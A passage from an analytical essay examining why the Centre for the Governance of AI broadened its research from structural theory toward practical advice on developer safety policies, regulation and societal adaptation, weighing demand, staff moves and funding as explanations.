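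Demand for practical help probably explains more of the choice. GovAI reported a growing number of requests for help from companies writing safety policies and governments writing rules. Its researchers advised companies on those policies, and Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models. Much of the risk management team's work in 2026 was likely to be about how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. The Centre has said it responded to these requests, but it is an inference that they moved its research away from structural theory.

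The dates of its analysis posts fit that inference fairly well. GovAI's website has one dated post from 2021 (on problems of cooperation), two from 2022 and eleven from 2023. Seven of the eleven came out between June and August, when governments were suddenly paying attention to AI. Five of those seven were about the practices or regulation of developers, including one on commitments that the White House had just obtained from AI companies.

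But both posts from 2022 came out before ChatGPT and were already about how to give people access to AI models. Demand after 2022 seems to have expanded the Centre's existing work on developers.

Departures are a weaker explanation, because Dafoe was already at DeepMind when the Centre said its core research would stay largely the same. Others moved into government. By November 2025, Jade Leung, an affiliate at the relaunch, was chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. Such moves may have left the Centre with fewer people who wanted to do theory and more contacts who needed practical advice. The Centre does not give either effect as a reason for changing topics in its announcements or annual report.

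The growing number of AI developers is a reason to study adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024. The Centre has not said that this is why it added resilience to its plans. If the argument had driven its priorities, its work would probably have shifted from developers towards the rest of society, but its 2025 and 2026 outputs still gave developers a lot of attention.

There is little evidence that funders caused the change. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported the Centre at the relaunch and still does. Its support can explain the change in topics only if its own interests or the conditions on its grants also changed. The larger of its two grants in February 2025 was for general support, which normally lets the recipient choose its projects. Researchers may still pick topics that they expect a major donor to like, and grant records would not reveal that.

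### Addition without replacement

The evidence better supports the view that the Centre added adaptation to its agenda while expanding its work on developers. In 2025 it set up two teams, one for risk management and one for threat modeling. For 2026, it planned to keep investing significantly in both areas, along with US policy and economics, and wrote that it "also" aimed to expand into resilience and the other new areas.

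The Centre planned to expand its 17-person research team by 25 to 50 percent, or about four to eight people. Even if all of them had gone to the four new areas, each area would have gained only one or two people, and the Centre wanted to enlarge its economics team as well. It had also warned that researchers' priorities might change substantially during the year. With so little planned growth, one would expect a small or delayed start on resilience.

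Some of the structural perspective also continues in the Centre's work on developers. One of the ten titles in that category, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examines policies that let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model. If two companies have such policies, a careless release by one can lead the other to lower its standards, which gives the first a reason not to raise its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this kind of competitive pressure in 2019, and the Centre planned to keep studying it in 2026.

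Agent infrastructure also combines structural remedies with adaptation. When a bank accepts only agents with a verified owner, it changes the conditions under which every developer and user operates, which is a structural remedy. The rule also counts as adaptation because it reduces harm without changing the model.
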